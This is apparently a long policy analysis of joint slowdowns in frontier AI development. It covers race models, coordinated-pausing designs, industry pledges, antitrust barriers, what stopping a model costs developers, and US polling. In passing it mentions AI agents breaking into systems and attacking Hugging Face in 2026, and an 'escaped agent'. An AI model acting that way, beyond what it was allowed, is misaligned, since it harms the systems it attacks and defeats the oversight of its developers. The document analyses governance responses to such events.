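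*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among any number of teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of ability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works. If it doesn't work, the result is a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

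The model has three other quantities. The number of teams is n. Enmity, e, runs from 0, where a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Ability varies at random between 0 and μ, so a high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or complete safety if that comes to 1 or more. With e = 1 and μ = 2, the paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

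| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

More rivals usually make the race more dangerous because a team's own precautions matter only if it wins. A team with four rivals is less likely to win than a team with one, so it has less to lose by cutting its precautions. An exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own ability. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

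Knowing rivals' abilities can be harmful because a leader that knows the second team is close behind has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. Lower enmity always helps, and halving it reduces the three risks for five teams to 20, 44 and 45 percent.

These percentages aren't forecasts, because the model assumes a race that ends once, with one winner, while real companies release one AI system after another and can respond to what their rivals did last time. The model also assumes a race without an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy about ability can make agreement harder by hindering trust.

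Companies that agree to slow down together need to know whether the others are keeping their promises, but learning exactly how far their rivals have got could restart the race. An evaluator embedded in a company could confirm a pause to its rivals without revealing how good its unreleased model is. Publishing test scores shows which company is ahead without showing whether any of them is being careful.

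### Designs for a joint slowdown

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out an early design in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). It has five steps:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. The developers study the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
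5. They resume once they have met agreed safety thresholds.

A joint pause could rely on public pressure, an agreement among developers, a single auditor that tests everyone's models, or a law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists such a pause as one way for developers to cooperate, alongside testing one another's models, sharing incident reports and pooling computing power for safety work.

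The third step might have helped in 2026. If Google had noticed Gemini's break-ins in May and warned its rivals, OpenAI could have checked its own test environment two months before its agents attacked Hugging Face. The warning might have been enough to prevent the attack, even without a pause.

The scheme's weakness is that one failed test stops every company. A company close to releasing a product would want a lenient test, while one that had fallen behind might welcome a long pause to catch up. The companies would also have to agree in advance on which work counts as "related". A false alarm would delay the whole industry, so the case for an outside auditor to judge the results is much stronger than when one company pauses alone.

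With a **conditional commitment**, a company promises to pause if named rivals do the same, so it avoids pausing alone, the worst result in both games. If the promise is binding and the rival can see that it is, the rival in the first game must choose between both pausing, for a payoff of 3, and both continuing, for a payoff of 1, so it pauses. Felstead notes an unusual commitment of this kind in OpenAI's charter, which promises that the company will stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to human-level AI first. But nobody has to accept OpenAI's offer, and OpenAI would decide whether a rival was safety-conscious enough. Some safety frameworks use conditions in the opposite way, letting a company relax its safeguards if a competitor does.

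**Shared capability checkpoints** let companies keep competing up to an agreed level of capability, but no company may go further until it shows that its safeguards are adequate. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed a version of this. They want progress past each threshold to depend on evidence of safeguards, and they want limits on how intelligent AI may become compared with people. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

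OpenAI would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, along with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI calls this measure its "closest approximation of model IQ" and has published its own progress on it. To pass the first threshold, a company would have to show that people could still monitor what its model was doing.

Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is a weak basis for a common rule. According to UA.News, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate it differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Later training can also make a model better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. The companies could agree on one calculation, but they would still need separate tests for the abilities that worry them most. OpenAI did not give a number for any threshold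 or say who would enforce one.

### From Seoul to the White House

Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, made a similar promise at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to define what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. The companies made the promise together, but each set its own thresholds and judged its own models, and no company had to stop because another's model exceeded its threshold. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause is hard to reconcile with its Seoul promise, and it shows that a voluntary commitment may do little to bind a company two years later.

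In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei adopted the phrase for his September essay, in which he proposed three steps. First, every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, governments would seek an agreement that included authoritarian states.

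Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" for research on how models go wrong. In 2023, he thought critics of slowing down had a good objection when they said nobody would know what to do with the extra time, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from their faults. He added that pacing didn't mean halting training or technical progress.

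The response was unusually supportive for such bitter competitors. Altman and Elon Musk both backed a slowdown within days, and Altman promised OpenAI would admit evaluators too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). But admitting evaluators, the first step, is the least demanding because a company can do it without delaying training or releases. The second step, agreeing on a slower pace, would require such delays, and Amodei himself described parts of it as "legally challenging".

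President Trump had rejected calls for a slowdown, but on 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes the accord's main measures as internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Amodei says the accord also advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. These measures could help outsiders find out what a company is doing, which any joint slowdown would require. But the accord has no legal force, and none of its measures limits the speed of development or requires one company to pause when another finds a danger.

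### What the companies have put into practice

| Proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | At work inside Anthropic since October; OpenAI signed agreements in November |
| Common safety standards | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had held talks; they had announced no standards |
| Shared capability thresholds | OpenAI had published its own perplexity figures; other companies had announced no common threshold |
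| Coordinated pausing after a failed test | No announced agreement |
| A joint limit on the speed of development | No announced agreement |

On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that the talks appeared to concern cooperation on safety, not a broader agreement to slow development. Despite the talks, OpenAI still complained in its November essay that it had to make important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards.

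The companies also kept releasing models. Anthropic and OpenAI did so even while they held back other work, and OpenAI released one on the day it signed the accord. Google, another signatory, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In September, Google employee Logan Kilpatrick had said that the company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself, one of the developments Amodei most wanted to slow.

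No company had promised to stop releasing models, so these releases don't show that anyone broke a promise. A slowdown in training would also take months to show in products. Still, a customer comparing the autumn of 2026 with the spring would have had trouble noticing one. The main exceptions, OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's delay of its next training run, were unilateral decisions that didn't depend on what rivals did.

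Amodei hopes that companies can improve one another's behaviour without any agreement, in what he calls a "race to the top". When new recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei says he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, those companies usually become more interested in the practice. This probably works for practices that attract staff and require little sacrifice, such as publishing research. It is less likely to persuade a rival to delay its best product, which many of its staff may have joined to build. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front of the race to lead by example, which encourages other companies to race harder. Amodei accepts that this tension is real but believes that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy.

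### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

A company can delay its own model for any reason, but if it agrees with its competitors to delay together, it may break competition law, which protects customers from rivals that agree to raise prices or supply less. An agreement to release fewer or weaker models looks a lot like an agreement to supply less.

US law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat the clearest cases, such as price-fixing, as illegal regardless of any benefits, but they judge many other agreements by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argues that cooperation should be judged by whether it is likely to harm consumers, for instance by restricting output or suppressing innovation. A joint pause deliberately does both, so it starts in a weak position even under this fairly permissive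 test.

An agreement to slow down may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule that banned members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to consider that argument because Congress had already decided that competition was in the public interest. AI companies would face the same objection if they justified a joint pause by saying that competition made AI dangerous. They would have a better chance arguing that an agreement on testing makes their products more trustworthy, and that a less restrictive agreement would not achieve this.

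EU law makes an agreed slowdown just as difficult. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and specifically mentions agreements to limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Although AI companies would be holding back a dangerous technology rather than a cleaner one, the case shows that an agreement about technology can count as a cartel even if it doesn't fix prices.

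The legal danger depends heavily on what the companies agree to do:

- **Sharing safety information** is the easiest to defend, provided that the companies don't also exchange prices, product plans or other commercial secrets.
- **Testing one another's models** can also bring clear benefits to customers. OpenAI and Anthropic ran a pilot exercise of this kind in 2025.
- **Agreeing on a safety standard** is riskier if large companies write it in a way that shuts out small ones.
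- **Agreeing when to train or release models** is the riskiest, because it directly limits what customers can buy.

Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter even lawful cooperation between companies. US agencies made this problem worse in 2024 by withdrawing guidelines, in place since 2000, on how they judged cooperation between competitors. In February 2026, the agencies opened a public inquiry into what should replace those guidelines.

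### Ways around the legal problem

American companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan before they carry it out. A favourable reply gives some reassurance, but it doesn't stop private customers from suing. Existing US laws also give some protection to competitors that do research together or share information about cyberattacks. Felstead would model new laws for AI on frameworks like these. Such frameworks suit cooperation on safety research much better than an agreement to hold research back.

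EU law allows an agreement that restricts competition if it improves products or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. Companies usually have to judge for themselves whether their agreement meets these conditions, although the Commission can give informal guidance on new questions. A short pause with a published trigger, open to every developer, might qualify, but an indefinite pause would be much harder to defend.

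OpenAI's Lehane said the company needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google. But OpenAI also asked some members of Congress how far competition law would allow an industry-wide slowdown, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI chiede al Congresso USA se rallentare l'IA è legale*. These positions are consistent, because discussing how to contain a model is legally much safer than agreeing when to build the next one. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by early October AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

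The companies had little success. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers and smaller technology companies also resisted Amodei's request for a narrow waiver. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a smaller exemption. Bloomberg reported in September that it had become part of the annual defence bill. The exemption would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. As described, it would protect a company that warned its rivals about an escaped agent, but not companies that then agreed to pause.

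A lawsuit reported on 21 September accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, of illegally coordinating to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The companies had not announced any agreement when the suit was filed. Public support for one another's ideas doesn't by itself prove an agreement, and the steady flow of new models makes harm to subscribers hard to show. But the suit gives the companies' lawyers a reason to advise against anything more definite than public support. The question was still unsettled in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether a joint slowdown should count as ordinary safety cooperation or need special protection.

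A law that required every company to wait would largely avoid the problem, because companies that obey the same rule aren't agreeing with one another. US competition law also generally lets rivals lobby together for such a rule. These are good practical reasons for Amodei's turn to legislation in November, in addition to the argument from the first game. But lobbying also lets the companies help shape the rules for their own industry, which their critics object to most.

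### Do the leading companies want to shut out their rivals?

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Regulatory capture means an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Ferguson made a similar charge in September 2026 when he compared the companies' requests to "moat digging". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse".

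The leading companies could gain from a slowdown. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller and Chinese competitors from catching up, as EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) explains. A voluntary slowdown might also delay stricter laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligent AI. It would give companies time to recover their spending on existing models, and a respectable excuse if progress slowed for other reasons. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei proposed a slowdown while his company was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares.

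Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that rules written for laboratories with many lawyers let those laboratories shut out new competitors. He also objects that Amodei discusses controlling AI at length but never discusses controlling the officials who would regulate it. The first objection is weaker, because Amodei's rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier.

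The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, while the debate about AI is taking place in public before a wary audience. That is a fair reason to doubt that the companies will get everything they want, but it is less reassuring about what they are trying to get. UA.News reports that in October 2026 somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, and that one of its lobbyists then promised to revise it. The public could object to the draft only because it was leaked. Part of the dispute was over whether federal rules would override state laws.

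A slowdown that applies only to the companies at the frontier gives everyone behind them time to catch up. Anthropic's six-week delay had this effect, since no rival had to match it. There is a serious risk of entrenching the leaders when the rules also apply to the companies behind them, or when complying costs a company of 200 people roughly as much as one of 5,000.

A company can also profit from a rule that the public needs, so its motives don't show whether the rule is good. The details of an agreement are better evidence. A limit would be a poor way to protect incumbents if it took effect only at the highest capability levels, let any developer pass by meeting a published standard, and expired unless an independent body renewed it. If the leading companies wrote the tests, kept the results private and decided when newcomers could pass, Ferguson's suspicion would be justified even if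 those companies sincerely feared AI.

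## Who bears the cost when AI is stopped?

When a government suspends one hosted model, the developer bears most of the loss. Its rivals may profit, because much of its lost revenue moves to them when customers switch. Those customers keep most of what they had. Under a halt on all frontier training, developers still earn money from existing models, but chip makers lose orders and investors lose the growth they paid for.

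| Party | Suspending one model | Halting frontier training for years |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Lost sales, and customers who don't come back | Lost growth, and long contracts for chips it may not need |
| Investors | A fall in one company's shares | A fall in shares across the industry |
| Chip makers | Very little, because they have already sold the chips | Fewer orders |
| Cloud firms | Little, if the developer must pay anyway | Unused data centres, and customers that may default |
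| Business customers | Interrupted work and the expense of switching | Slower improvement in the tools they use |
| Individual users | A service they rely on or, as with GPT-4o, are attached to | A longer wait for benefits such as new medicines |

### What the June stop cost Anthropic

In May 2026 Anthropic put its revenue at an annual rate of $47 billion. The June directive kept Fable 5 off the market for 19 days. Nineteen days of all the company's revenue would be

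$47 billion × 19 ÷ 365 ≈ $2.4 billion

The quarterly figures give the same result. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion from April to June, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), an article on a German stock-market site. That is about $127 million a day, or $2.4 billion over 19 days.

This figure is an upper limit, and the true loss was probably far smaller, because Anthropic's other models kept running. If the two withdrawn models would have brought in a fifth of revenue, and half of that spending moved to other Claude models, Anthropic lost about $240 million. Both fractions are guesses, and probably generous for a model that was three days old.

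Losing customers permanently could cost more than the stop. If customers who provided 5 percent of revenue had left for good, Anthropic would have lost about $2.35 billion every year, nearly as much as the maximum cost of the whole stop. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) reports that two business clients bring in about a fifth of the company's revenue, so a few departures could cause a loss of this size.

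Anthropic's growth slowed after the stop. Revenue rose by about 147 percent from the first quarter to the second, but by only 47 percent from the second to the third. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to other causes, including unpopular Opus models, Fable's rules on keeping customers' data and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Growth of 147 percent a quarter could hardly have lasted anyway. The stop may have made some customers trust Anthropic less, but we can't tell from these figures how much, if at all, that slowed growth.

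### Bills that continue during a stop

Stopping is becoming more expensive for developers, because they have to keep paying for computing power during a stop and those bills are growing. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, and expects to pay it about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). By comparison, Anthropic spent about $5 billion on infrastructure and computing in the whole third quarter, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026).

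If the SpaceXAI chips stood idle for six weeks, Anthropic would waste about $4.3 billion. But a company that delays a training run can use the chips to serve customers, so the six-week delay Anthropic announced in November probably wasted much less. Suspending a popular model hurts a developer's finances more. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that Anthropic's revenue depends mostly on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. A suspension cuts revenue immediately without reducing those costs.

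Anthropic could survive a stop of several weeks. Mowshowitz reports that it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before it sold shares to the public. A stop of several years would be much more dangerous for the company, because it can't cancel most of its computing contracts.

The industry's financial figures vary in reliability. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that the journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public and that the *Financial Times* verified them. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) attributes OpenAI's revenue rate for October 2026 to an unnamed source who spoke to Reuters. In September, unnamed sources had told Axios that the rate was near $70 billion, which OpenAI reportedly expected to reach only by the end of the year. For Anthropic, *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026),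 from a German site, gives an estimate by the stockbroker GF Securities.

| Figure | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue, 2025 | $13.1 billion, with an operating loss of $20.9 billion | Audited, but known only from press reports |
| OpenAI's annual revenue rate, October 2026 | $50 billion | Unnamed source |
| Anthropic's revenue, January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion, with an operating loss of $1.3 billion | Company-stated, unaudited |
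| Anthropic's annual revenue rate, end of October 2026 | $81 billion | Stockbroker's estimate |
| Anthropic's computing contracts, over roughly the next decade | $450–475 billion | Press totals from its prospectus |
| Capital spending planned for 2026 by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | About $725 billion, before Amazon and Alphabet raised their plans in July | Company plans, added up by the *Financial Times* |

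Data-centre debt is harder to add up, because much of it is held by private lenders and by companies set up to own a single project. Worry about this debt helped cause sharp swings in AI shares in November, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). Debt makes a long halt harder than share ownership does, because borrowers have to pay interest on fixed dates, while shareholders can wait for the halt to end.

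Money already spent on data centres is no reason to run a dangerous model. But data centres keep their value only while demand for computing continues, so their owners and lenders have a strong interest in opposing a halt. This interest would be weaker if the halt covered only training and the data centres could still run existing models.

Many of the companies that supply AI developers also own part of them, so a halt could reduce both their sales and the value of their stakes in the developers. Nearly half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs for 2025 went to Microsoft, one of its investors. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC bought Anthropic shares in a private sale, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

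### Do the losers organise better than the winners?

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that a small group whose members each have a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have a little. Members of the large group receive the benefit whether or not they help to win it, and one person's help makes almost no difference.

Suppose a halt would cost ten companies $1 billion each and benefit 300 million people by $100 each. The public would gain three times what the companies lose. If one company could cut the chance of the halt by two percentage points by spending $10 million on lobbying, it would avoid an expected loss of $20 million, twice what it spent. A citizen who gave $10 to lobbying for the halt, with the same effect per dollar, would raise their own expected gain by only two ten-thousandths of a cent, so they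 have no financial reason to give.

Nvidia would lose orders in a halt and has opposed a slowdown, which fits this argument well. If the argument is right, chip makers will probably fight limits on future training much harder than the suspension of one hosted model, which costs them almost nothing.

Anthropic and OpenAI are among the few companies with the most to lose if AI is stopped, yet their leaders have asked for a slower pace. One explanation is that slower releases could improve their finances. If a model costs $5 billion to train and earns $1 billion a month after running costs, replacing it after six months leaves a profit of $1 billion, while replacing it after nine months leaves $4 billion. This works only if rivals slow down too, because otherwise customers leave for a better model.

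Anthropic's account of its business supports that condition. According to *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026), the draft prospectus that Reuters reviewed in September tied customer use, and therefore revenue, to new models, and described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as "inherent to remaining at the frontier". The company therefore expects to lose by slowing down alone, but it might gain from a rule that also slows its rivals. This is consistent with Olson's argument, since a few large companies could organise for such a rule as easily as against it.

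Developers also have a stake in preventing one another's accidents. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier model could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. Chip makers share some of this risk, but the models regulators would withdraw belong to developers.

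Members of the public can lose from a stop as well as gain from one. Future patients who would benefit from AI-assisted research are as scattered as the people a halt would protect, and most of them don't know who they are. Small groups of users can also organise against a stop, as GPT-4o's subscribers did. Some people who want a halt organise too, even though their own effort is unlikely to benefit them much. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Olson's argument ignores motives such as fear and moral conviction, which can matter more than money when the danger is death.

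### What Anthropic's stock-market listing changes

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, becoming the first frontier AI company to sell shares to the public. The company and its founders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion. A private sale added $26 billion. The listing raised more than any before it, although SpaceX's June listing eventually reached $85.7 billion after its banks used an option to buy extra shares.

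According to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its assessments might lead it to delay a release, restrict access or withhold a model. It said it might also have to withdraw or retrain models already in use "at significant expense". These warnings make it harder for a shareholder to claim later that a pause came as a surprise.

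Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which gives its directors more legal freedom to pause than those of an ordinary company. They must balance shareholders' interests with the company's public mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* (2026) explains that the law protects directors who make an informed decision in which they have no personal interest. Shareholders who hold 2 percent of the stock, or $2 million worth, can sue if directors neglect the mission. But courts have decided very few such cases, and no law requires an independent audit of whether a company follows its mission.

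This duty allows directors to choose an expensive pause but does not require one. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation is stricter on paper, requiring the board to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' interests, on safety and security issues.

Outside shareholders also have little power to force a release. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the seven founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on many matters and that an independent trust elects a majority of the board. The same arrangement makes it hard for outsiders to force a pause. Sharma notes that investors can enforce the trust's terms in court only if they have held at least 10 percent of certain voting shares for a year.

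The founders have a financial interest in the share price. Their combined stake was worth nearly $150 billion at the listing price, so a 10 percent fall would cost them about $15 billion on paper. Their promise to give away 80 percent of their wealth, reported in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), weakens that incentive but doesn't remove it. Thousands of employees also hold shares, and the company may need their support during a long pause.

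On 30 November, when Anthropic announced the delay of its next training run, its shares closed 15.9 percent higher at $106.45. This added about $190 billion to its market value, roughly eighty times the ceiling for the June stop. But index funds were forced to buy the shares, and investors had heard rumours of strong November sales and of an Anthropic announcement about encryption. The shares had also fallen to $73.85 five days earlier without any announcement of a delay. The rise therefore shows only that a short delay need not cause a sell-off. A pause that stopped Anthropic from selling its main product would give investors a much stronger reason to sell.

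### Making a stop cheaper

Reducing the cost of a stop lets officials and companies act on weaker evidence. In the earlier example, the withdrawal cost $2 billion and made sense at a 4 percent chance of harm. If customers had tested a fallback and this reduced the cost to $500 million, a 1 percent chance would be enough.

Sharma suggests that, before approving a launch, boards "fund the pause" by asking the finance chief to work out what a 90-day delay would cost. The calculation would include computing bills, promises to customers and staff pay. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic's SpaceXAI contract would cost it $9.3 billion over that period, about 7 percent of the cash and short-term investments it held in June. A board that knows the cost of a delay in advance is less likely to discover during an emergency that it can't afford one.

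Companies could also use contracts to share the cost. A cloud company could let a developer postpone payments during a safety stop, or find another customer for the chips. Finding another customer would work well when one developer stops, but in a general halt every developer would have spare chips at once. Business customers could ask for notice when a developer weakens its safeguards, and for the right to end their contracts.

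Compensation is harder to design. Governments pay farmers for animals culled during disease outbreaks, partly so that farmers report illness early. A similar payment could make a developer more willing to report a dangerous model. But paying for every stop would reward companies for building dangerous models, and officials with a limited budget might hesitate to order a stop. It would be better to pay only when a later review finds the model was safe, and to cover fixed costs but not lost profits.

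Liability, by contrast, makes it more expensive to continue. In the same example, a developer that expected to pay for $50 billion of the damage, instead of $10 billion, would stop at an 8 percent chance of harm instead of 40 percent. Anthropic already tells investors that people could sue it over harm from its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so liability is weakest against the largest disasters.

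Insurance can help a hospital or small business that loses an AI service through no fault of its own. But thousands of customers may depend on the same model, so insurers could face all their claims on the same day. Insurers could limit this risk by charging less to customers with a tested fallback, or by refusing to cover those without one.

A halt of several years would be expensive even with these measures. Anthropic alone was worth about $1.4 trillion at the end of November, and much of that value depended on future growth, so full compensation for the industry would cost far more than most governments could afford. If a halt stopped new frontier training but let companies keep selling models they had shown to be safe, they would still have revenue to pay their lenders and suppliers.

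## Do governments and voters want to stop dangerous AI?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but polls give much weaker evidence that they want it halted. President Trump refuses to slow AI down, although his government forced Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026. The incidents of that summer led to lawsuits, inquiries and a lot of campaigning, but by early December they had not led to an American law that gives an official the power to stop a model.

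### What the polls asked

In late September 2026, the polling centre AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought it was developing too fast and only 8 percent too slowly. Among Democrats, 76 percent thought it was too fast, compared with 54 percent of Republicans. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports on another poll that month, in which half of 1,502 registered voters said AI was developing too fast. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, had just launched the organisation that paid for the second poll.

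Someone who answers "too fast" may want anything from better testing to a permanent ban. The more specific questions come mostly from groups that campaign for regulation, such as the Future of Life Institute. Its report *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 adults in September and October 2025. In that survey, 64 percent opposed developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe, about three-quarters wanted strong regulation, and 5 percent supported unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because people who didn't choose the unregulated option may have had no opinion or been happy with a race under rules.

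On 10 and 11 June 2026, another campaign group asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. Mandatory safety and security standards beat every alternative, and having no regulation always lost, according to AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The poll took place before the government acted against Anthropic and a month before the attack on Hugging Face, so support for rules did not depend on either event. Together, the polls suggest that most Americans would let development continue once somebody had shown it was safe. They provide little evidence on whether people would accept losing a model they already use.

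People could answer differently if a question mentioned the drawbacks of slowing AI down. In an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten people rated keeping AI under human control as an extremely or very important aim for the government, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Roughly half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. But people rated each aim separately and never had to choose between them. A better test would ask half the sample whether AI should slow down, and the other half whether it should slow down even if China didn't.

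Mentioning jobs would probably raise support for a slowdown, because people blame job losses on AI rather than on efforts to stop it. Mentioning data centres would probably raise it too. In a late-September Quinnipiac University poll, nearly three-quarters of voters opposed a data centre in their community, including 55 percent of Republicans, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). A similar share preferred candidates who wanted stricter guardrails.

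It is harder to tell how much any of this matters to voters. In the poll for Bores's organisation, AI came last on a list of 13 issues. In a November exit poll, however, 56 percent of voters called "AI and data centers" crucial or a major factor in their decision, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Two months of bad news could partly explain the difference, but the questions also differed. A voter can call ten issues a major factor, while a ranking forces a choice. The exit poll also grouped AI with data centres, and someone worried about a nearby data centre's noise and electricity demand may have no view on whether officials should be able to shut down a model.

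### The superintelligence statement

The best-known public demand for a halt is a statement that the Future of Life Institute published on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which the institute defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in".

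More than 700 people had signed at the launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), and a Center for AI Safety newsletter later put the total above 50,000. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists an unusual mix of signatories, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, President Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a papal adviser on AI, evangelical leaders, and Prince Harry and Meghan.

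Russell denied that the statement asked for a ban or a moratorium "in the usual sense", and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures. That is true of the first condition, but the second would keep the prohibition in place even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, as long as the public still didn't want it. The statement leaves open who would judge whether either condition had been met, and who would enforce the prohibition. Bannon and Rice were able to sign the same text partly because it was vague, and they might well disagree about a bill.

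### The Trump administration's position

Trump opposes slowing down AI on grounds of competition and growth. He argues that China would gain an advantage if American companies held back, and has compared AI's likely effect with those of the Industrial Revolution and the internet. He thinks regulation should not stifle AI, and has dismissed people who call for a slowdown as "negative forces", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

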